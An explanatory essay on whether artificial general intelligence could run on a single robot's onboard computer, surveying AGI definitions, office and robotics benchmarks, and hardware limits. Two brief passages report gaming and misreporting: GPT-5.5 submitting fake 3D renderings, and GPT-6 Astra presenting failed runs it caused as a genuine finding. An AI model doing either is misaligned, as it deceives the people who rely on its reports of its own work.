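# What artificial general intelligence would mean in practice, and whether it could run inside a single robot

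## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the range of mental work a capable adult can do, from following an argument to learning an unfamiliar trade. Definitions differ on how capable a system must be and how to test it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of AI, defines AGI as a system that does at least as well as people on all, or almost all, cognitive tasks. Here, AGI means AI that matches a capable adult across that range of mental work.

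Under the same definition, cognitive tasks include writing, programming and analysing data, but not physical work. An AGI therefore needs no body. It could run in a datacentre, a building full of networked computers, and do everything through a screen. In a robot, it would also have to move about and handle things, and it would have to do without most of the datacentre's equipment, because a mobile robot has to carry its computer and power it from a battery. Could the computing that AGI needs fit inside one such robot, or would the robot have to depend on a datacentre elsewhere?

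### Narrow and general systems

A chess program is the usual example of narrow AI, a system that does one kind of task. It may beat every living player, and an ordinary phone can run it. But it cannot play draughts or read a letter until someone rebuilds or retrains it.

The standard case in *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study of the computing that mobile robots need, is an assistant robot asked to find all the dirty dishes in an office and bring them to the kitchen sink. The robot has to search for things that look like dishes, travel to each one without hitting anybody, grasp it, and carry the collection to the sink. It also has to make judgments that nobody can list in advance, such as whether a half-full mug beside a keyboard is dirty or its owner is coming back for it. A robot trained only for this errand, in this one office, would still be narrow. A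 general system should also be able, without retraining, to work out why the dishwasher is leaking and write to the landlord about it.

Today's chatbots and some robot models lie between the two. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do a variety of tasks, a much lower standard than AGI.

The contrast matters for hardware because narrow systems already fit in robots. Factory machines have followed hand-written rules on small built-in computers for decades. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that more open-ended jobs require more planning, so a specialist's whole model can stay on the robot while a generalist needs a large one. If this is right, much of the disagreement about AGI is about how steeply the computing required rises with generality, and how far better engineering can reduce it.

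### The computing terms

Today's general-purpose systems are neural networks, which computers store mostly as a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. A billion parameters at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes of memory. Quantisation means storing them with fewer bits, so at 4 bits each they take up half a gigabyte. This can reduce accuracy, since four bits can represent only sixteen values.

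Training sets the model's numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. For a leading model, the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, and it can take far less time and far fewer chips. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a chip module built for robots, can run a language model with 70 billion parameters.

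Thor is a convenient reference point for the remaining terms. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists 128 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. The chip can perform 1,035 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA also advertises 2,070 trillion, but that speed requires a pattern of zeros in the weights that the chip can skip.

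A chip's memory speed often limits a model more than its arithmetic speed does. A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of a word, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. For 70 billion parameters that is 140 billion operations, so Thor's arithmetic units could in principle produce more than 7,000 tokens a second. But the chip also has to read the parameters from memory for every token. At 4 bits each they fill 35 gigabytes, and Thor's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read them, is 273 gigabytes a second. One pass therefore takes about an eighth of a second, which limits a single conversation to around eight tokens a second, nearly a thousand times fewer than the arithmetic would allow. Maheshwari reports 12.6 tokens a second for a model of this size with up to eight requests in progress, since one pass through memory can serve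 several requests together. For some robot models, especially those that generate video, arithmetic can be the tighter limit.

Two methods ease the problem. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, at each step. In the same NVIDIA benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model with about 3 billion active produced 226 tokens a second, against 79 for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters at every step. Memory still has to hold all 30 billion. The second method, distillation, trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and would need more than twice Thor's memory even at 4 bits per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 needs about 3.5 gigabytes and ran on Thor at 305 tokens a second. The student can't do everything the teacher can, and whether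 artificial general intelligence could run inside a single robot depends partly on how much ability is lost.

### Onboard, edge and cloud

A robot's computing can happen in three places. Onboard computing runs on the robot itself. Edge computing runs on a nearby machine, for example in the same building, which the robot reaches by Wi-Fi or a private mobile network. Cloud computing runs in a remote datacentre.

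Pohland and colleagues tested onboard computers from NVIDIA's Jetson family, including Thor. At the edge, they used a small workstation, the DGX Spark, and a server with an NVIDIA L4 chip. In the cloud, they used an NVIDIA A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. This A100 has less memory than Thor but reads its memory about seven times as fast, at roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second. A datacentre can also join many such chips when a model is too large for one.

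Running the computation outside the robot adds delay. Pohland and colleagues put Wi-Fi delay at a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one, and using the cloud adds the time it takes to cross the wider network. The robot also has to keep sending its camera images, and if the link drops, it gets nothing back.

### Planning and acting

How much a delay matters depends on which part of the robot's software is waiting. Many general robot systems have a slow planning layer, which works out what to do, and a fast action layer, which turns that into movement. In the dish errand, the planning layer chooses the blue mug by the window as the next target, and the action layer steers the hand to it. The action layer is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

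The two run at very different rates. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of layered robot systems, describes Helix, the model the company Figure built for its humanoid robots. Its planner runs seven to nine times a second and passes a compact string of numbers to a movement network that runs 200 times a second. In Hi Robot, another system in the survey, the upper layer sends the lower one a subtask in words about once a second. Servo loops, simple controllers that convert a target position into motor force, sit beneath both layers and run at up to 1,000 cycles a second, according to Zhang and Deng's *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026).

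At 200 steps a second, each step lasts five milliseconds, so a 30-millisecond round trip over Wi-Fi would last six steps. That delay would barely affect a planner that updates once a second. Chiam and colleagues add that planning runs asynchronously from the control loop, so the action layer can keep following the last plan until the next one arrives. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the fast layer keeps the robot moving while the slow one monitors progress and replans when needed. This is why planning is the natural part to run remotely, and why engineers commonly say that only planning can tolerate network delay.

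That holds as a rule of thumb, but it needs a qualification. By Zhang and Deng's figures, a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to run once, while the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Robots get round this with action chunks. The model outputs half a second to two seconds of movement at once, and the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. A chunk can cover a network delay in the same way. Chiam and colleagues report that the company Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model, including the action layer, on a datacentre chip outside the robot. But the robot can't respond to what it sees while it carries out a chunk. If the mug slips halfway through, only the servo loops respond, and they hold the commanded position whether or not that helps. A person's grip reflex corrects a slip within about 75 milliseconds.

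How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the task. Pohland and colleagues allow seconds to minutes for updating a robot's map of its surroundings, and seconds for answering a question about a room. For π0.5, a VLA that already outputs actions in chunks, they want the whole cycle done in 100 to 200 milliseconds. Planning can't wait indefinitely either. When researchers use GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, as a robot's planner, each call takes tens of seconds, almost all of it spent on reasoning and almost none on the network. Zhang and Deng point out that the scene may have changed by the time the arm moves.

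### Which version of the question

People who disagree about whether AGI could fit in a robot are often answering different questions.

Some people who ask whether AGI could run inside a robot mean the first AGI. If a large laboratory builds it, it will probably run on whatever hardware the laboratory owns, with little effort to make it efficient, so it is unlikely to be inside a robot. If a small group finds a new method, the first version might need only modest hardware. Other people mean a later system, made smaller by years of quantisation, distillation and better design. Someone can consistently expect the first AGI to fill a datacentre and a later one to fit in a backpack.

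Training a general model is a separate question from running one. Suppose a training run keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months. One chip of the same kind would need 25,000 years, and Chiam and colleagues rate Thor at about a tenth of the computing power of NVIDIA's B200, a current datacentre chip. With anything like present methods, then, no robot will train a general model from scratch, though one might still run it. A robot might also do the smaller kind of learning that any new employee does in the first week, such as where the mugs go. It can keep some of that as notes for the model to read, or as a library of saved routines, without changing the model's parameters. Whether notes and routines are enough for a system that deserves the name AGI is unsettled. If the system had to keep adjusting its parameters, the onboard computer would need capacity for that too.

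A robot also has to think quickly. A machine that took a day to do an hour's thinking might still be an AGI by the definition above and could be useful at a desk, but it would make a poor robot. The eight tokens a second worked out earlier are faster than ordinary speech, but many current models improve their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning first. At that rate, the robot would have to wait more than four minutes for 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

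The question from here on is whether a finished, optimised AGI could run at about human speed on the computing hardware that one mobile robot carries, with no outside connection. "Finished" excludes the original training, and "optimised" allows any efficiency gain engineers can find. The hardware has to share the robot's power, cooling and weight allowance with its motors. The question doesn't specify a year, so an answer that holds for the chips of 2026 might not hold for those of 2040.

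The question has three competing answers. The first is that an AGI will fit on a robot's own computer, because general intelligence needs less computing than today's largest models use. The second is that it will need a datacentre, because broad ability takes more memory and computing than a mobile machine can power and cool. The third is that the work will be split, with fast control on the robot and heavy reasoning elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues take this view and call such a cascade "inevitable". Strictly, a split means the answer is no, because a robot that loses its planner when it loses its signal does not contain an AGI. People may still end up building a split system, and someone who only wants the dishes collected would notice the difference mainly when the network failed. The sections below take one kind of evidence at a time, beginning with tests of what present systems can do,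 and consider what each implies for all three answers.

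## How general today's AI is, by test

We can't work out how much hardware an AGI needs until we can recognise one. At least four definitions are precise enough to check against a working system, and they sometimes give different results for the same machine. The differences are easiest to see in an ordinary workplace, such as a lettings agency whose eight staff show flats, chase rent and deal with leaking dishwashers.

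### Four definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. For the agency, this would be like hiring a bright person from another trade. The newcomer may know no tenancy law at first, but can read a file, follow an angry phone call, and remember days later which landlord insists on approving every repair. The definition covers these core abilities but not the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

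OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". With such a system, the agency's owner could fill most vacancies and stop checking what it did. Read literally, the definition includes physical work such as plumbing, so a system might need a robot body to qualify. But many people who use the definition have only computer work in mind.

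In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale that rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. The scale has several levels, so it doesn't require a single date for the arrival of AGI. An "emerging" system is about level with an unskilled person, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The next two grades require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top grade requires outperforming all humans. At the agency, the same system might be expert at drafting leases but only emerging at fitting twelve viewings into one afternoon. Its general grade would be the level it reached on most kinds of mental work.

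In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. He argued against measuring skill at any fixed list of tasks, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. If the agency switched to booking software that came out last week, Chollet would ask how many mistakes the system made before it could use the program, compared with a human trainee.

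Different definitions of AGI can give very different results for the same model. A model that writes flawless leases but forgets every conversation overnight could do enough useful work to justify its cost, and it might reach expert level across most desk work, but it would fail the well-educated-adult test.

### The ten-ability test

Hendrycks and colleagues turned their definition into a test based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The researchers take ten broad abilities from the theory and give each 10% of the total score.

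Each ability breaks down into narrower skills. General knowledge, for instance, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and one history question is about the aims of the Congress of Vienna. A tester sets tasks of each kind, judges the answers by hand and adds up the points. A system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI.

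The procedure has no fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. It also means two testers could reach different totals for the same model.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with up to ten points for each ability.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
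|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
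| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and doing simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while its score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. The memory tasks test whether a system can learn something new and remember it later, such as a user's correction, the steps of a procedure or the gist of a film. An ordinary chatbot's parameters stay fixed after training, so it starts each conversation with the same knowledge, and at the lettings agency it would need the same briefing every morning. Saved notes can help, but something has to choose what to record and find the right note when it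 is needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch from their test because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. The closest task to a motor skill, one of ten under speed, is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. A system could therefore score 100% and be unable to pick up a mug. For a robot, the test is mainly relevant to the planning layer, and physical skill needs separate tests. GPT-5's score of three out of ten for speed, which includes reaction time, is also discouraging for robotics, given that the model ran on datacentre hardware.

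These totals are now old, and in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain points for reasoning, but they could gain none for mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The framework would give Astra the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5, because it measures only whether a system can match an educated adult.

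### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, so a strong ability can make up for a missing one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a complete failure in one ability should limit the whole, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting storage.

Two hypothetical job applicants are scored on three abilities. Ana gets 60%, 60% and 60%, and Ben gets 90%, 90% and 0%. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 60% for both. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is still 60% for Ana but 0% for Ben, because one of his scores is zero. If that score rises to 10%, his arithmetic mean rises to 63% and his geometric mean to 43%. The harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, would then be about 25%.

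All three belong to one family, the generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen power p, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati calculates Mₚ for values of p between −1 and 1 and averages the results, so that the answer doesn't hang on one degree of strictness. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the published total.)

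The 24% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on how Fourati treats scores of zero. A true zero would reduce every mean with p at or below 0 to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. If the floor were one-hundredth instead, the scores in the table would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39% rather than about 15%, and an overall score of about 36%. No memory test can distinguish a millionth of an adult's ability from a hundredth. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%, but a rough match with one test is weak evidence for the formula.

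The objection holds up better than the number. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory-storage score of 30%. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. A person with profound amnesia can hold an intelligent conversation but still be unable to keep the lettings agency's diary. Whether the ordinary average or a stricter one is the better guide depends on how well notes can replace memory.

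### Office and research work

OpenAI's 2025 test GDPval gives models realistic tasks from many occupations, such as writing a legal brief or forecasting sales. Experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors.

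Two pieces by the research organisation Epoch AI give reasons to doubt that a result like this meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that GDPval is a poor early indicator of automation because models beat it soon after its release, as they do most benchmarks. *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. High scores would mean that people delegate more of their work, as programmers already do, but someone would still have to define the tasks.

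The choice of tasks matters too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The test leaves out industries such as government and real estate because its designers want to concentrate on fields where they expect AI to have the most impact. A high score is therefore weak evidence of generality, and almost no evidence of how well a model would do the work of a lettings agency.

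The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects instead of tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real commissions on the freelance site Upwork, in 23 fields from architecture to audio production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. US export controls cut that evaluation short at 218 projects, but Fable would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

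Some of that gain came from using a second AI agent to inspect each delivery as a demanding client would and send it back for corrections, with a budget of up to $150 per project. Human judges also proved necessary, because an automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling job, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the model file. The index is a fair test of whether AI can do most paid work, but a harsh test of AGI if that means matching a well-educated adult, because few adults could deliver both an architect's drawings and an animated film.

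A trial at Epoch AI comes closer to hiring someone (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave each of six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

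Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have earned the easier points. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

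While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A careless junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but most would become suspicious when a fifth of the results came back empty.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with those two models and four others, and still none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Models have improved at easier tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

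It is debatable how much this trial shows about AGI. Epoch is a single organisation with particular tastes, and 11 tasks is a small sample. Many well-educated adults would also fail on their first day there. But a new employee who got the house style wrong would receive comments and do better the next week, while the models had one attempt per task and no chance to improve from feedback.

Results vary widely between models in longer simulations. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which 18 models each worked through simulated nine-hour office days, following the organisation's rules while their responsibilities changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but thirteen models completed fewer than a fifth. Conclusions about today's AI can therefore depend heavily on which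 model someone has tried.

AI laboratories also measure the work they give their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers coding agents used inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, success varied with the type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

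These percentages count only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, probably ones they expected an agent to manage. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed since March, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone. If researchers now delegate harder work, the figures could understate the improvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Outside evaluators also see fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

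### Learning something new

By Chollet's definition, the most relevant results come from tests a model can't have prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation Chollet co-founded, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. On this evidence, a leading model can work out an unfamiliar system about as efficiently as a person.

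Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests a slower kind of learning: whether models improve with practice when they repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they do. GPT-6 Astra came out later, so it may do better. Even if it doesn't, the EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible, because everything the player has discovered in ARC-AGI-3 can stay in view until the game ends, whereas a board-game player has to carry lessons from one session to the next. This looks like the memory gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

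Models have progressed in the same way on another game, Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with this strategy game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The improvement came largely from developers releasing new models, whereas a human player improves by playing. At the lettings agency, this would be like replacing a trainee every few months with a more talented one, instead of keeping one who learns the job in a month.

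### Whether AGI has already arrived

In a 2023 essay for *Noema*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived because language models had achieved its most important part, generality. One system could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and take on new tasks from ordinary instructions. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. If generality is what matters, later improvements in reliability are refinements of something that already exists.

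In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is general and often expert but falls well behind people in some areas. He defines AGI fairly narrowly, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. When asked to turn a small programmable keyboard into a games console, Fable read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students.

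Mollick has more reservations about Fable's judgment than about its errors. Its first version of an online literature course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but noticed none of them itself. Mollick also halted the business before it launched, partly because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money. His definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, which makes up most of a lettings agency's work.

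Opponents give more weight to the unevenness. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, describes Fable getting a simple question wrong a few weeks after it had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The piece also paraphrases an online exchange in which one person wonders how a model so good at mathematics can recommend a café that closed two years ago, and another asks whether they have ever met a mathematician. That reply is fair, because human experts are uneven too. But a mathematician who walks to a closed café will remember next time, and the evidence for present models is weakest on this kind of learning from experience.

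AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* judges AI instead by its effect on the world. It argues that AGI would completely upend everyone's life, and since this hasn't happened, the astonishing things models now do are possible without AGI. But companies can take years to reorganise around a new tool, so a true AGI might exist for some time before ordinary life changed much. Hong and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the modest economic effects so far, which is that AI's work saves less labour than its score suggests when a person must find and fix every mistake.

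On the capable-adult definition used here, the opponents have the better case for now, because present systems don't yet reliably learn a job by doing it, though they exceed most adults at a great many tasks. If Fable 5.2 is close enough to count as AGI, then AGI needs no more computing power than Fable 5.2 already uses, and the remaining task is to shrink it. If lasting memory and better judgment are still missing, adding them could make the system larger, or might only require a different design. Shrinking a system already seems to reduce its ability. All the leading scores above come from models that run in datacentres, and in Epoch's October trial the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

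## How general today's robots are, by test

A system could pass every test described so far without touching anything. A robot that collects dirty mugs also has to move in ways that suit each mug and desk, and one that has practised in one kitchen may fumble in another. Researchers therefore judge a robot's generality mainly by how well it performs when something changes.

### From camera images to movement

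A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that Physical Intelligence built for two-armed robots on wheels. Given the instruction "put the dishes in the sink", the model takes in camera images and joint positions and first outputs the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller attached network, the action expert, turns that step and the images into an action chunk, with 50 targets a second for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Servo loops follow these targets, and the cycle repeats with new images.

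The action expert uses a method called flow matching, because there is often more than one good movement. A hand can reach round a vase from the left or the right, but a network that averaged the two would knock the vase over. Flow matching starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form one plausible movement. During training, the network sees a demonstrated movement A blended with random noise ε:

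A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose a joint should turn to 30 degrees and its random starting value is −10. The difference is 40, so five equal steps of 8 degrees bring it to 30.

Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. At run time they ask for top quality and no mistakes. They can also give the model a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter image model draws these pictures, and another model with π0.7's design can supply step-by-step instructions. The full system therefore needs perhaps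 24 billion parameters.

A world action model (WAM) begins as a video generator instead. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built NVIDIA's DreamZero from a 14-billion-parameter network that had learned from web video how scenes unfold. They trained it further on about 500 hours of people steering a robot by remote control in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and offices. DreamZero takes an instruction and recent camera frames, and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with 48 movement targets to match. In probability terms:

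p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor predicts a video of the instruction being carried out, and the second predicts which movements would produce that video. One network learns both. After each chunk, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

Ye and colleagues use an example to explain the appeal of video. A VLA can move a can of cola to a picture of Taylor Swift, because web data taught it what Taylor Swift looks like and robot data taught it to move cans. It will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data doesn't include that skill. Video contains much more information about how a lace behaves when someone pulls it than still pictures and captions do.

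### New rooms, new objects and new tasks

A new room is the easiest change to handle. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials of each task. They report consistent success at clearing dishes, filling drawers and putting clothes in a laundry basket. Scores included partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. They also trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 places and tested them in mock-up rooms. The 104-place version did about as well as a control model trained on recordings from the test rooms, which suggests that for simple tidying, enough variety in training nearly removes the disadvantage of being somewhere new.

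Unfamiliar kinds of object were harder. When the robot had to pick out a named item from a kitchen counter, success rose as the training data covered more places, but more slowly for categories missing from the robot data. Leaving web data out of training made results on those categories significantly worse. A robot that has never handled a whisk may still find one if its model was trained on pictures of whisks.

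Success rates fall furthest when the task itself is new. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, but 60–80% of the time at new tasks or at tasks new to that particular robot. It could scoop rice into a cooker or wipe a pair of headphones without any robot data for those jobs. It couldn't do longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, when simply asked to, but it could load the air fryer if a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a model to give the instructions, and it did about as well as the human coach.

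Ye and colleagues use a stricter definition of a new task. Folding a black shirt after training on red ones counts as familiar, while folding socks counts as new because the motion is different. They ran 80 attempts at ten familiar tasks and 80 at ten new ones, all in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. DreamZero completed 62% of the work on the familiar tasks and 40% on the new ones. The best VLA in the comparison completed 27% and 16%.

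Robots can also struggle to combine familiar steps in new ways. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) includes results for a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi on 50 tasks in simulated kitchens. The model succeeded at 80% of single-step tasks, 57% of multi-step tasks it had practised and 32% of multi-step tasks it hadn't.

| Model | What was new | Familiar | New | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | The task, or the task on that robot | Often over 90% | 60–80% | Success |
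| DreamZero | The task | 62% | 40% | Share of task done |
| Xiaomi's model | The combination of steps, in simulation | 57% | 32% | Success |
| π0.5 | The combination of steps, in simulation | 7% | 1% | Success |

The drops are only a rough measure of how much novelty affects performance, because the new tasks may have been inherently harder. Partial credit can also make a robot seem more capable than it is. A robot that gathered every mug but dropped them all just short of the sink would score well for progress. On a different robot arm, DreamZero completed 49% of the work across 20 new tasks but finished only 22.5% of its attempts (9 of 40).

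Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its training in folding laundry came from other robots. Ten very experienced human operators, who had never folded shirts with these arms either, did the same task by remote control. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%. The model also changed its grip to suit the bigger arms, approaching the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle.

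Nearly all these figures come from the developers, who chose the tasks. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data, it is hard to be certain that a task is new. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) spread the testing across seven universities, where evaluators compared pairs of models in more than 600 trials without a fixed list of tasks or settings. They found that this ranked models more accurately than conventional central testing. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best robot would get the dishes done. On a broad set of 42 simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model came first among the ten in its comparison but finished only 14% of its attempts, and fewer than 4% when the instructions were open-ended.

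### Language models at the controls

General language models overtook specialised robot models on one prominent index in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that they now rank first and second, and attributes the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Across five sets of tests, the best system could do 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five by November, up from 25% in August and 17% a year before that. Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it has some interest in the subject seeming urgent, but a change this large is hard to dismiss.

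These models learned little of this from robot demonstrations. They apply what they know about objects, space and programming, and they can improve by trying again. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of that ability. Each model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then does the tasks in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This is close to the learning on the job that models lacked in office tests, although here they need their notes only until the scoring.

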